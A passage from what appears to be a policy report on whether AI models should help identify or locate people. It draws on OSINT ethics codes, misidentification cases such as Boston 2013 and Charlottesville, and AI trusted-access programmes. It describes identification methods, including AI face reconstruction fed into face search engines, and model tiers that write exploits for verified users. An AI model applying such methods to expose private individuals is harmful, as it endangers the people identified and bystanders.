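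| Public interest | Would this expose wrongdoing or help the public to make informed decisions? | Only from a longer exchange, in which the user explains the investigation. The model still can't confirm that the explanation is true. |
| The subject's role | Does this person have power or responsibility that bears on the matter? | From one request, if it names a public figure or shows a rank or office. Otherwise only from a longer exchange, and sometimes only after someone has identified the person. |
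| Necessity | Does the finding depend on this fact? | Only from a longer exchange about what the user is trying to establish. |
| Least intrusion | Would a less precise fact or another source do? | Only from a longer exchange. One request shows how precise an answer the user wants, but seldom how precise an answer they need. |
| Likely harm | Who could use this against the person, and what could they do? | Not at all in most cases, because it depends on who is looking for the person and what else is public. Some requests do contain obvious danger signs. |
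| Strength of evidence | Is this right, and how do we know? | From one request for the model's own inference, although its stated confidence is an imperfect guide. Only from a longer exchange for the user's other evidence. |
| Care with bystanders | Does the material expose anyone besides the subject? | From one request, if they are visible or named. Not at all for whether the user will blur or remove them before publishing. |

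Likely harm is the hardest of these to judge, even for people who know the setting well. *Deploying OSINT in armed conflict settings* (Millett, 2023) recounts an example from the researcher Nathaniel Raymond, who showed how an armed group could find demobilised child soldiers by combining public reports and statistics from several aid agencies. Each report might have passed a harm test on its own. A model answering a single request is in a similar position to each agency, because it has no information about what its answer will be combined with.

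Publication can also harm people nobody has identified, and a rule against naming private individuals would not protect them. Millett describes drone footage from eastern Ukraine published online by the OSCE, which was monitoring the ceasefire there. The footage risked alerting the Russian authorities to an undocumented crossing, and civilians allegedly lost some of their access to schools, workplaces and health services as a result.

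Models are well placed to notice bystanders, because details such as a child in the background or the photographer's reflection are visible in the picture itself. A hurried investigator may miss them. If the model warned users about such details, it would help those who want to protect people, and it would not have to refuse anyone. The warning would not stop a user who is looking for the photographer.

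### Most of the tests come after the inference

The larger difficulty for a gate is that investigators apply many of these tests when they decide what to publish, after they have worked out the name or the place.

Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) opens with a composite of several real dilemmas. Investigators geolocate a video of a Russian convoy in occupied Ukraine and discover that a Ukrainian civilian filmed it from their own flat. Publishing the full geolocation would help readers trust the video, but it could also lead the occupying forces to the civilian. Geolocating the video creates this danger, but it is also how the investigators learn that they should withhold the location.

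A journalist interviewed for the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022) described a similar case. Their team had a video of a missile strike in the Middle East and had been in touch with the person who took it. They left the video out of the story because they realised that viewers could work out the building, the flat and even the window it was filmed from. If a model had refused to locate the clip because someone might be at risk, the journalists might not have seen how easily others could find their source.

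A person's role may also become clear only after investigators identify them. One of Hanham's cases, based on a dilemma real analysts faced but with the names changed, concerns a ship suspected of moving fuel from North Korea in breach of sanctions. To find the owner, an analyst searched ownership records, utility bills and charitable donations, then looked up his address on Google Earth. The ship had cost well over a million dollars, but its owner turned out to be a 72-year-old Cambodian who lived in a one-room house with a metal roof and helped out at a family restaurant.

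The analysts suspected that someone had duped the man. They took the case to a major news outlet, which sent a local reporter to speak to him. He said he had no idea that anyone had bought a ship in his name. The outlet published the documents linking him to the ship, along with his side of the story.

If a gate had required the analyst to show that the owner was a legitimate target before it helped find him, he would have looked like one, because records named him as the owner of a smuggling ship. The evidence that he was probably a victim came from looking into his private life, including where he lived, which a stalker would also want to know.

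Some requirements apply earlier. The Berkeley Protocol calls for an assessment before collection, and investigators write the ObSINT public interest statement before most of the research. The Engine Room's *Responsible Open Source Investigations Workbook* (2022) is meant for every step of an investigation, on the principle "Just because you can, doesn't mean you should". These requirements mostly govern what people collect and why, and leave investigators to judge when to go further and work out which street a photo shows.

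Professional codes can do this because investigators who have made a finding can still limit who sees it, publish only part of it or publish nothing. When Bellingcat used images of executed Armenian soldiers, it obscured the bodies so that readers could see only where they lay, which was all the investigation needed. Its researcher Aiganysh Aidarbekova sometimes has to collect information about the relatives of officials suspected of corruption, to connect people with places. If the relatives have done nothing wrong, she has to choose between showing readers how she reached her findings and protecting their privacy.

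A developer can't take back an answer once the model has given it, so the developer has to decide whether to allow a request at a stage when a professional would still be gathering the facts needed to decide whether to publish. Applying the codes' publication tests to requests would therefore be stricter than the codes themselves.

### Who follows the codes

None of these codes is binding. Millett finds that the law places few restraints on non-state investigators in armed conflicts, leaving a patchwork of voluntary standards based on a limited understanding of the harm investigations can do. He also objects that the Berkeley Protocol's main reason for protecting privacy is that a court might exclude evidence obtained by violating it. This criticism is somewhat unfair, since the protocol also calls on investigators to check that collecting material won't violate anyone's privacy, and lists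 protecting the rights of sources among its aims.

Millett does not ask for binding law, because heavy legal duties might deter useful investigations along with harmful ones. He would prefer stronger and more uniform codes, but recognises that this will be difficult when investigators have such different purposes. The ObSINT guidelines describe their drafters as a small group offering a starting point, and invite others to challenge it.

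Pérez de Acha has a different complaint, that the Berkeley Protocol suits prosecutors but is of little use to journalists. She thinks reporters can barely understand its language, and that it is unreasonable to expect someone on deadline to keep a formal chain of custody (a record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence). She also rejects data minimisation for journalists, who gather material according to whether it is relevant to the story.

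The protocol addresses part of this by acknowledging that its methods and record-keeping may be more rigorous than is usual in journalism, and it expects investigators to adapt them to their own work. The two sides differ less on data minimisation than they appear to, because the protocol's test for collecting something also includes relevance to the investigation. They disagree mainly about formal assessments and deletion policies. This still matters for gates, because a developer that treated limited collection as a sign of good faith would be applying a prosecutor's standard to reporters.

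Pérez de Acha proposes her own rules, some of which came up in a class she taught with Koenig and the journalist David Barstow. One bans doxxing, which she distinguishes from naming people in the public interest. She considers it accountability journalism to name a commander responsible for a documented atrocity, but unethical to publish a private individual's home address or daily routine. Her examples don't cover the commander's home address. Bellingcat's necessity test would probably rule out publishing it unless the house itself were part of the evidence.

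The codes are also written for investigators who have colleagues to consult, and many don't. Bellingcat staff can take dilemmas to an ethics committee, which logs its decisions as precedents. The Stanley Center interviewed 20 analysts and 8 journalists and found that they had often faced such decisions alone, with little guidance. One analyst's team had named individuals in a report on suspected sanctions evasion. The team was confident in its analysis, but the analyst later wondered whether naming people had been appropriate.

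The Stanley Center workbook partly addresses this problem, since Hanham wrote it for freelancers as well as large organisations. An analyst with nobody to consult can imagine announcing the decision on television, or how someone they trust would react. This is better than nothing, but an imagined critic knows only what the analyst knows, and can't point out a mistake the analyst has missed, such as a satellite image that shows the wrong street.

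*Amid War in Ukraine, Open-Source Intelligence Investigators Need Better Ethics*, an opinion piece by an investigator in Scientific American, argues that much of the fast-growing open-source community gives little thought to ethics, because social media rewards whoever posts first. The piece doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it mentions one case in which open-source researchers investigating war crimes in Ukraine misidentified an innocent man and put his name and address online.

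## When investigators named private people: the disputes

The innocent man whom researchers named in that Ukrainian investigation could complain that they had the wrong person. Other people who were correctly identified have also complained, because they saw themselves as private individuals with no public role relevant to the matter. Better checking would address mistaken identity, but not the question of whether anyone should have published the correct names at all.

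### Wrong names

After two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, users of Reddit, 4chan and other forums searched photos of the crowd for suspicious people, such as anyone with a backpack. Some came to believe that one bomber was Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing for a month. They had little evidence beyond his resemblance to a man in the FBI's pictures. According to GBH's *Social Media's Rush To Judgment In The Boston Bombings* (2013), his family had set up a Facebook page hoping he would see it and call home. They took it down because it drew so much abuse.

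At about three in the morning, a tweet claimed that Boston police had named two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Tripathi. According to CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015), an officer on the police scanner had spelled out the surname Mulugeta as "M as in Mike" in an unrelated matter, and nobody on the scanner had mentioned Tripathi. Reporters from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters called Tripathi's family anyway, and his sister had 58 missed calls in about an hour. The FBI named the real suspects that morning. Tripathi had killed himself a month before the bombing, but his death became known only four days after the tweet.

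A resemblance was not enough evidence to name Tripathi, and the scanner report that seemed to confirm the accusation was almost certainly the forum rumour repeated. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologised for "online witch hunts" that had "started with noble intentions". BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"* also reports that the creator of the site's bomber-hunting forum, when asked whether it had been worth it, replied, "Not even slightly." But Martin doubted that closing the forum would have helped, because the main thread about Tripathi was elsewhere on Reddit.

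Four years later, white nationalists marched with torches through the University of Virginia in Charlottesville, and one of them wore an "Arkansas Engineering" shirt. Amateur investigators decided he was Kyle Quinn, a professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Arkansas. The Independent's *Charlottesville* recounts that both men had beards and similar builds. Quinn had spent that evening at an art museum and a restaurant in Arkansas. Strangers posted his home address and demanded that the university fire him, and he and his wife went to stay with a colleague. A local art director tried to correct dozens of people who had named Quinn online, but some refused to change their minds.

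A researcher at Storyful, which verifies social media posts, pointed out in GBH's *Kyle Quinn Hid At A Friend's House After Being Misidentified On Twitter* (2017) that the marcher wore glasses and Quinn wore none in his university portrait. That is weak evidence, since many people wear glasses only some of the time, but it should have prompted someone to check. The university checked by phoning Quinn to ask where he was. According to Raw Story's *Outed Charlottesville marcher* (2017), the Arkansas Times then found the right man, a former engineering student.

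Some of the false accusations from Charlottesville were deliberate. After a driver killed a counter-protester there, far-right users on 4chan and 8chan spread collages of fake evidence against an unrelated person, according to the Media Manipulation Casebook's *Evidence Collage*. The collages would have looked much like the sincere accusations to anyone scrolling past.

### Right names that people still dispute

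Many of the names that came out of Charlottesville were correct. The Twitter account @YesYoureRacist posted photos of marchers, and followers wrote in to say they had been at school or in a class with some of them. KAZU (2017) reports that one man left his job at a hot dog restaurant after his employer confronted him. Another man's father published a letter disavowing his son because strangers had begun to target the whole family. Alexa Koenig, who worked on the Berkeley Protocol, has criticised this method even when it produces the right name. In *Wanted* (Sen, 2019), she lists crowdsourcing information about images without blurring the subject's identity among the field's problems. The photo circulates before anyone knows who is in it, so the relatives have no protection either.

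The best-known dispute over a correct name began in April 2022, when the Washington Post reporter Taylor Lorenz named Chaya Raichik as the person behind the anonymous Twitter account Libs of TikTok (Lorenz, 2022, *Meet the woman behind Libs of TikTok*). The account had 648,000 followers and reposted videos, mostly by LGBTQ people, often with captions meant to provoke outrage. Raichik was selling real estate in Brooklyn when she started it. The evidence was good because she had registered the account's website under her full name, with a phone number that also appeared on her real estate profile, and the account had once used her name as its handle.

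Lorenz justified naming Raichik by pointing to the influence of her account, Libs of TikTok. The press secretary of Florida's governor said it had opened her eyes to what schools teach about gender and sexuality, and Raichik boasted that several teachers had lost their jobs after she featured them. One former teacher in Oklahoma received death threats. AllSides' *Was Libs of TikTok Doxxed by The Washington Post?* collects objections to the article. The journalist Glenn Greenwald argued that reporters should expose "powerful institutions", and that it was "gross" to expose private citizens for having bad politics. Seth Dillon, who runs the satirical site Babylon Bee, called the article "pure intimidation", designed to make Raichik too afraid to continue.

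Both sides accept that power justifies scrutiny, but they disagree about whether someone can have power without holding office. Under the professional codes, the test is whether a person has power or responsibility that bears on the matter. Someone whose account is cited by a governor's office while the state is passing a law on the subject seems to meet it. Naming Raichik was therefore defensible, but publishing some of the other details was not. The article linked to a page about her real estate licence, which she said showed her personal address. The Post removed the link within hours, while its managing editor was saying that the paper "did not publish or link to any details about her personal life". According to The Click's *Why Is It Hard for Journalists To Understand What 'Doxxing' Is?*, the Post later called the link "unnecessary", which amounts to admitting that it failed the necessity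 test.

Critics were also angry that Lorenz had knocked on doors to find Raichik. Poynter, which trains journalists, defended this as a way to make sure Lorenz had the right Chaya Raichik and to give Raichik a chance to reply. The step that looked most like harassment was also a way to check her identity, and nobody took such a step before accusing Quinn. The article did not silence Libs of TikTok, which passed a million followers a week later, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

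Withholding a name can also cause a dispute. In 2017 CNN identified the Reddit user behind a widely shared meme but decided not to name him because he was a private citizen who had apologised. According to Poynter, the network added that it "reserves the right to publish his identity should any of that change". Critics responded with the hashtag #CNNBlackmail. CNN had applied the role test in his favour, but by making that protection depend on his behaviour, it came close to threatening him.

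Databases of Russian soldiers raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the first months of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the independent researcher Jennefer Harper worked on a list of participating soldiers and their personal details, to keep a record of men who might have committed war crimes. The public interest in such a record was obvious once news of Bucha spread. Harper told Bellingcat that she still wonders whether the work was ethical, because many of the men probably had little choice about going to war.

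Her doubt would remain even if every entry were correct. Serving in an invading army is a reason to investigate someone, but it isn't evidence that he killed a civilian. A list shared only with prosecutors would serve most of her purpose and expose the conscripts far less than a public one. The law offers some guidance for states, if not for volunteers. Millett notes in *Open-Source Intelligence, Armed Conflict, and the Rights to Privacy and Data Protection* that the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war from "public curiosity", and that this protection may cover their private data.

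### Volunteers who sent names to the FBI

Many of the rioters who broke into the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 filmed themselves doing it, leaving the FBI an enormous amount of footage to sort through. Hundreds of volunteers, some calling themselves Sedition Hunters, started sorting it too. Michigan Public's *The FBI Keeps Using Clues From Volunteer Sleuths* (2021) describes how they worked. A stay-at-home mother in Washington state logged details such as a pink hat in a spreadsheet so that others could follow one person through several videos. A Danish volunteer used the songs playing in the background to work out when clips were filmed. A group called Deep State Dogs went frame by frame through footage of a man using a Taser on a police officer, then looked for the same Taser in other clips until they found one that showed his face.

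By August 2021, prosecutors had filed more than 575 criminal complaints over the January 6 riot, and at least 13 cases mentioned the Sedition Hunters by name. Some volunteers used face recognition software. In PBS's *How citizen investigators are helping the FBI track down Jan. 6 rioters*, one of them describes running a rioter's face through it and getting a picture of him at work. The volunteers sent the FBI his name and evidence of what he had done, and he was later arrested.

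In an interview with Marcotte (2023), *Meet the online sleuths who cracked Jan. 6*, Ryan Reilly, an NBC reporter who wrote a book about the volunteers, attributes their success to checking one another's identifications, in something like peer review, and to leaders who insisted on sending names to the FBI instead of posting them. He believes many people are in prison who would otherwise be free. The volunteers' effect is hard to measure because, as ABC17 News noted, it was often unclear whether the FBI had already identified the same suspects. The indictment over the Taser attack does not mention Deep State Dogs, although prosecutors cited two of the group's videos in other filings.

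Reilly concedes that some people may have posted names in the first days. One person named was David Quintavalle, a retired Chicago firefighter whom Twitter users accused of throwing a fire extinguisher at police. CBS News' *Former Chicago Firefighter Fights To Clear Name* quotes a voicemail in which a stranger called him a murderer. The man in the footage wore a hat marked CFD. According to Statter911's *Mystery solved* (2021), the FBI arrested a retired firefighter from Chester, Pennsylvania, after a tip from someone who knew him. His old department has the same initials as Chicago's.

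Sending a name to the police instead of posting it on Twitter gives somebody else a chance to catch a mistake. It also limits who learns the name, as the codes recommend. But how safe this is depends on the police force. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told NPR that many police departments with face recognition would be more likely to pursue Black Lives Matter protesters than insurrectionists. And a volunteer who reported the exiled soldier's address to the authorities of his own country would be giving it to the officer who wants him silenced.

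### Masked immigration officers

In the United States, the dispute has since moved to government officers who work in masks, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have during many arrests. In June 2025 Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, founded a website called ICE List to name them. According to a Politico report carried by Yahoo, an AI tool takes screenshots from videos of arrests and generates its best guess at the uncovered face. Volunteers then run the generated faces through search engines such as PimEyes, which finds photos of similar faces online. Skinner told Politico that the tool works if at least 35% of the face is visible. By his own count, repeated in Harrison Dupré's *Activists Are Using AI to Identify Masked ICE Agents*, the team had used it to identify at least 20 officers.

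The evidence is shaky because the model may have invented up to 65% of the face, so the search engine may return someone who resembles the invention more than the officer. The volunteers compare the results with other sources, which helps if they find something independent of the face, such as a record of where the person works. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To 'Identify' ICE Officers* is critical of the masks, but argues that there is no reason to think activists will handle false positives better than the police do. When asked about an industry code that forbids collecting people's biometric data without their knowledge and consent, Skinner said that the code covers companies that provide face recognition, and that he only uses the technology.

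Supporters of identifying officers argue that people have a right to know who is using force on them. Kyle McDonald, an artist who built a site for identifying Los Angeles police officers by their faces, said in 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, "We deserve to know who is shooting us in the face". The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, says masks protect officers and their families from retaliation. Police1, a news site for police, calls ICE List a "doxxing site".

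Leaks have since overtaken face searches as a source of names. Putman (2026), in *'ICE List' doxxing site alleges DHS whistleblower leaked identities of 4,500 agents*, reported Skinner's statement in January 2026 that a whistleblower in the department had sent him about 4,500 names, roughly 2,000 of them for frontline officers and 2,500 for support staff. On 28 October the non-profit Distributed Denial of Secrets published 41,191 of the department's records, including names, work emails, phone numbers and office locations. Three days later, Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online*, reported that the US government had responded with takedown notices and that Europeans had built a search engine for the files. The hackers behind the leak said the department's employees hold information on everyone else, so "it's only fair that we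 have theirs".

The argument from force supports naming an officer who drags someone into an unmarked car, because the family needs a name to file a complaint or sue. It is much weaker for the 2,500 support staff, some of whom may never have met a detainee. Like the list of Russian soldiers, the leaks include people because of who employs them, not what they did. ICE List's AI identifications start from a video of an arrest, so they are better targeted than the leaks but more likely to name the wrong person.

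### Are amateurs the problem?

Marcotte says that most online communities of amateur detectives make things worse, but presents the Sedition Hunters as an exception. John Scott-Railton, a researcher who organised some of the earliest volunteer work on the Capitol riot, was more positive. In GBH's *How Online Sleuths Identified Rioters At The Capitol* (2021), he called crowdsourcing "an excellent mechanism for surfacing clues" but no replacement for a formal investigation.

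Professional journalists have made the same mistakes. During the Boston manhunt, the New York Post ran a front-page photo of two innocent teenage runners under the headline "Bag Men". In November 2025 the Blaze, a conservative news outlet, relied on an analysis of how a former Capitol Police officer, Shauni Kerkhoff, walked to report that she was a "forensic match" for the person who had planted pipe bombs in Washington the night before the January 6 riot. The American Bar Association warns against identifying a suspect by gait alone, according to SAN's *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case*. Kerkhoff alleges in a lawsuit, described in The Bulwark's *Lawsuit*, that the FBI acted on the claim by sending bomb-sniffing dogs, agents in tactical gear and a helicopter to her home. In December the FBI announced that its suspect was a man. The Blaze then fired the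 reporter and retracted the story, according to Law & Crime.

Some amateurs were careful about naming people, and some journalists were not. The Sedition Hunters did better than the Boston crowd mainly because a second person checked each name and the group kept names off social media. During the Boston manhunt, Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photographer who found Reddit users' work useful for his own reporting, had posted a comment telling them it was unethical to share the names of suspects, victims or people who had merely been in the area.

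These cases don't show how often amateurs or professionals name the wrong person, because there are only a handful of them and they became well known for going very badly or unusually well. Cases usually go unreported when a volunteer suspects the wrong man, checks and drops it, or when a stalker finds the right address. Even for the Sedition Hunters, there is a count of court cases that mention them but no count of the people they wrongly suspected.

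### What each kind of gate would have done

The Boston crowd had no language model, so we can only guess what would happen if the same people had today's models. Some of the damage would also have been beyond any developer's control. The false scanner tweet, the licence link and the leaked personnel files did not depend on a model, and ICE List's volunteers search for faces on PimEyes.

Restricting access by the user's identity would have worked badly in these cases. A rule that admitted journalists would have let in Lorenz, who was right, but also the Blaze's reporter, who was wrong, and the reporters who phoned Tripathi's family all night. It would have kept out the Reddit users, but also the mother with the spreadsheet and the volunteer who described himself in HuffPost's *The FBI's Secret Weapon In The Capitol Attack Manhunt* as "some idiot sitting here in his garage". Admitting only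 organisations where a second person checks identifications would fit the evidence better. The Sedition Hunters might have passed such a test, if a developer could find a way to verify an anonymous group's internal review.

Asking users for their purpose would have helped even less. The people trying to identify the Boston bombers, the marchers and the masked officers could all have given a public-interest reason, and most would have meant it, but the 4chan users could have given the same reason insincerely. Asking what the user will do with the name might be more useful, since sending names to the FBI and posting them led to very different results in January 2021. A model can't hold anyone to their answer, but the question might make a sincere volunteer hesitate before posting.

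A check on a request's content can be used to assess the person pictured, but Quinn and Quintavalle were misidentified and weren't in the pictures at all. A rule that let models help identify people filmed attacking someone would permit the search for the man with the Taser, and also the search for the man with the fire extinguisher, which produced Quintavalle's name. Content can also be misleading about a person's role. A video of an arrest shows that a masked man is an officer, but the generated portrait that a volunteer receives may show only a face. Raichik's website registration, seen without the Twitter account, would have looked like an estate agent's details.

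A model that refused all face comparisons would have prevented some of these mistakes, but it would also have blocked a way to catch them. Someone who doubted the accusation against Quinn could have uploaded both photos and asked whether they showed the same man. If the model had pointed out the glasses, the art director would have had something to show the people he was arguing with. A gate that treats that question as an attempt to identify a stranger would refuse the person trying to clear Quinn.

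Patterns of use are hard to interpret for a different reason. Harper, Skinner's volunteers and the Sedition Hunters all worked through large numbers of people, as a security service does after a demonstration. Lorenz searched for one woman's old usernames, phone number and address, which is what a stalker would do. The Boston crowd would have looked the most innocent, because thousands of people might each have asked one question about one photo. A developer would have noticed a problem only by counting how many users had suddenly begun asking about the same missing student.

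## Restricting access by who the user is

A trusted-access programme asks users to prove who they are, which nobody who searched for the Boston bombers had to do, and then gives verified users a model with fewer restrictions in one sensitive field. The most developed programmes are OpenAI's and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, where requests are just as hard to judge as requests to identify or locate someone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing the code or someone planning to break into it.

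### Two working programmes

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Two months later, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets to use them. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI explained that it didn't think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted access to depend on objective criteria such as identity checks. The programmer Simon Willison was less impressed, pointing out in *14th April 2026* (2026) that anyone who wanted the best tools still had to fill in a separate application.

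OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how verifying users changes what a model will do for them. A user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines, or a filter flags the chat. For a verified user, the same model writes the attack and a vulnerable server to try it on. If the user then asks to test the attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines again, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group of users, builds the tool. Since nothing in the prompt proves that the user may attack that website, OpenAI relies on what it knows about the account.

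In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, and Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often models carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for Red users. Blue probably makes more difference to everyday defensive work, which the test did not cover.

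Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. By late November, OpenAI was also applying its standard safeguards to its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyone without Red. A lone researcher who passes every identity check therefore gets those models with the same restrictions as everyone else without Red. This falls well short of OpenAI's stated aim of serving legitimate users "large and small". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had already been meeting high refusal rates.

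The checks are strict. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check through the company Persona, along with other signals such as the health of the user's device. OpenAI also began to require a hardware security key, a small physical device that the user needs to log in, and doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone instead. It announced the rule for 1 September 2026, and existing individual members had until 1 October to comply.

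The ID check links the account to a real person, and the key makes the account hard to steal, but the owner can still lend the account to someone else. OpenAI doesn't offer the programme in every region. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, has had three tiers since October 2026. In the table below, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

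| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents | Penetration testing, writing attack tools | Testing power grids, bank transfer systems and other critical infrastructure |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
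| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a physical photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

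Verified users still face limits. In every tier, Anthropic bars mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. This requirement would be a problem for reporters with confidential sources.

### Nothing similar for investigators

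Trusted access has spread to biology. OpenAI's trusted access programme for biology research is open to vetted organisations (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*), and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use GPT‑Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model, since September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Anthropic is setting up a life sciences programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants.

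No developer appears to offer journalists or human rights investigators anything similar for identifying or locating people. OpenAI's academy for news organisations provides training and example uses, but not looser safeguards. OpenAI also offers stronger account security to journalists and political dissidents, whom it lists among the people with most to lose if someone takes over their account. The closest thing to a press tier comes from Resemble AI, which gives a news outlet 90 deepfake scans a month to share among up to three people. The scans can help show that a video is fake, but they don't help investigators work out where a video was filmed.

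Joining one of the existing programmes wouldn't help investigators either, since Anthropic's cyber verification changes only its cyber safeguards. For now, the lack of a press programme may not hinder them much, because many models will try to locate a photo for anybody who asks. It would matter a great deal if developers began making their models refuse such requests by default.

### What would replace the security certificate

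The evidence in the cybersecurity programmes is meant to show who the user is, whether they really do this kind of work, and whether they have permission. Identity checks would work for investigators much as they do now, and a record of past work would carry over reasonably well. Permission would not carry over, because a war-crimes researcher can't ask a commander to authorise a search for him. A penetration tester, by contrast, has the agreement of the system's owner, and Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test.

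The nearest substitute is approval from the researcher's own side, such as an editor or a lawyer who agrees that the search is justified. This is a weaker safeguard than approval from a system's owner, who has good reason to refuse a reckless test, because an editor who approves a reckless search puts somebody else at risk.

| Security evidence | Possible equivalent | Who would issue it | Main problem |
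|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID | The same | A government | An exile's own government may refuse to renew a passport |
| Credit for finding a vulnerability | Bylines, or court filings that cite the user's work | Publishers and courts | Beginners have none, and some people publish anonymously for their safety |
| Certificate in security testing | Certificate in open-source methods | Universities and training groups | It proves skill, which a stalker can also acquire |
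| Business registration | Registration as a newsroom or human rights group | A government | A hostile government can close a newsroom |
| Consent of the system's owner | Written approval from an editor or lawyer | The user's own organisation | The person the user is looking for has no say |

A developer could also ask how an organisation supervises its own people. On OpenAI's biology form, applicants make declarations about their channels for reporting misconduct, their reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. They must also agree to tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours. A developer could ask investigators whether they check each name a second time, a practice that set the Sedition Hunters apart. But the answer would only be a signed promise, and an anonymous volunteer group may have nobody willing to sign.

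### Who counts as a journalist

Deciding who counts as a journalist is hard, as American law shows, so admitting journalists may not be simpler than judging each organisation's supervision. Many US states have shield laws, which protect journalists from having to reveal their sources in court, and legislatures and judges have had to decide whom these laws cover. The Supreme Court foresaw the difficulty in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), when it declined to create a constitutional privilege for reporters. It observed that judges would have to define who qualified, and that press freedom belongs to the "lonely pamphleteer" as much as to a large publisher.

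Florida's shield law covers people who regularly gather or publish news for a living and who obtained the information while working for a news organisation, as an employee or a contractor. It explicitly excludes book authors. A developer could check whether a user meets a rule like this by asking for a contract or a payslip. But the rule would exclude the volunteers who found Capitol rioters, and the freelance reporter with the photo of the exiled soldier, because she wants to check his account before she sells her article.

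Other courts have looked at what a person does. In *von Bulow v. von Bulow* (1987), a federal appeals court asked whether someone had intended, from the start of their research, to share the results with the public. A person can meet that test without an employer. But the court ruled after the research had taken place and could examine witnesses and documents, while a developer has to decide whether to grant access beforehand, relying mostly on the user's word.

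The medium can matter too. In *Too Much Media v. Hale* (2011), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused shield-law protection to a woman who had posted claims on a message board and said she was investigating the online pornography business. The court held that a message board was not similar enough to the news media listed in the state's law. Much open-source investigation also appears first on forums and social media, so a similar rule would exclude careful investigators as well as careless ones.

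Another problem with press accreditation is that the bodies that issue it have their own interests. In 2014 the journalists who run the US Senate's press gallery refused a credential to SCOTUSblog, a leading source of news about the Supreme Court, over its ties to a law firm that argued cases there. Their concern about independence was reasonable but had little to do with whether the site's reporting was accurate. Governments can have worse motives. Russia declared Bellingcat an "undesirable" organisation in 2022, which makes it an offence there to take part in its work. A developer that relied on Russian recognition would exclude a group whose published standards are among the most detailed in the field.

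### Freelancers, exiles and volunteers

A programme for investigators would therefore need to offer several ways to qualify. Freelancers often need to do the research before anyone will commission the story, so past bylines would be better evidence for them than a letter from an editor, though someone working on a first investigation would have neither.

Exiled reporters may have long publication records but no valid passport, or good reasons not to give a copy of one to a company abroad. A press freedom group or a journalists' union in their new country could vouch for them, but it would then have to guard a list of people whom a hostile government wants to find. Restricting access by country would make access harder for a repressive state's security service, but also for the reporters who still work there. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes secure logins, reports that OpenAI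 is tightening restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions.

A human rights group could also adapt Anthropic's rules on work for clients to its volunteers and freelancers. Under those rules, a security firm can apply to offer a managed service, in which its own staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The client never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. The group's staff could likewise use the model on behalf of volunteers and freelancers, telling them the country where a photo was taken but not the street.

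Having an organisation handle requests is attractive because it has a reputation to lose and a person decides how much the user needs to know. But this takes staff time, which small groups don't have, and a freelancer might have to describe an unpublished story to a possible competitor. During a breaking event such as the Boston manhunt, requests would pile up while people on forums kept guessing at the suspects' identities.

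### Clearview AI and GeoSpy

Two companies closer to this subject have already restricted access by who the user is. Both ended up favouring government clients.

Clearview AI sells face recognition software that matches an uploaded photo against billions of images. When the company settled a lawsuit in 2022, Business Insider noted that more than 200 private organisations had used the software. Employees of Walmart and Bank of America had run searches, and the billionaire head of a grocery chain reportedly used it to spy on his daughter's dates.

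The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups had sued Clearview under an Illinois law on biometric data. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview may no longer give private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, with narrow exceptions that don't include the press. It also may not give access to government employees acting outside their official capacity. The agreement barred Illinois agencies from using the database for five years, but Clearview could still work for federal agencies and for police in other states.

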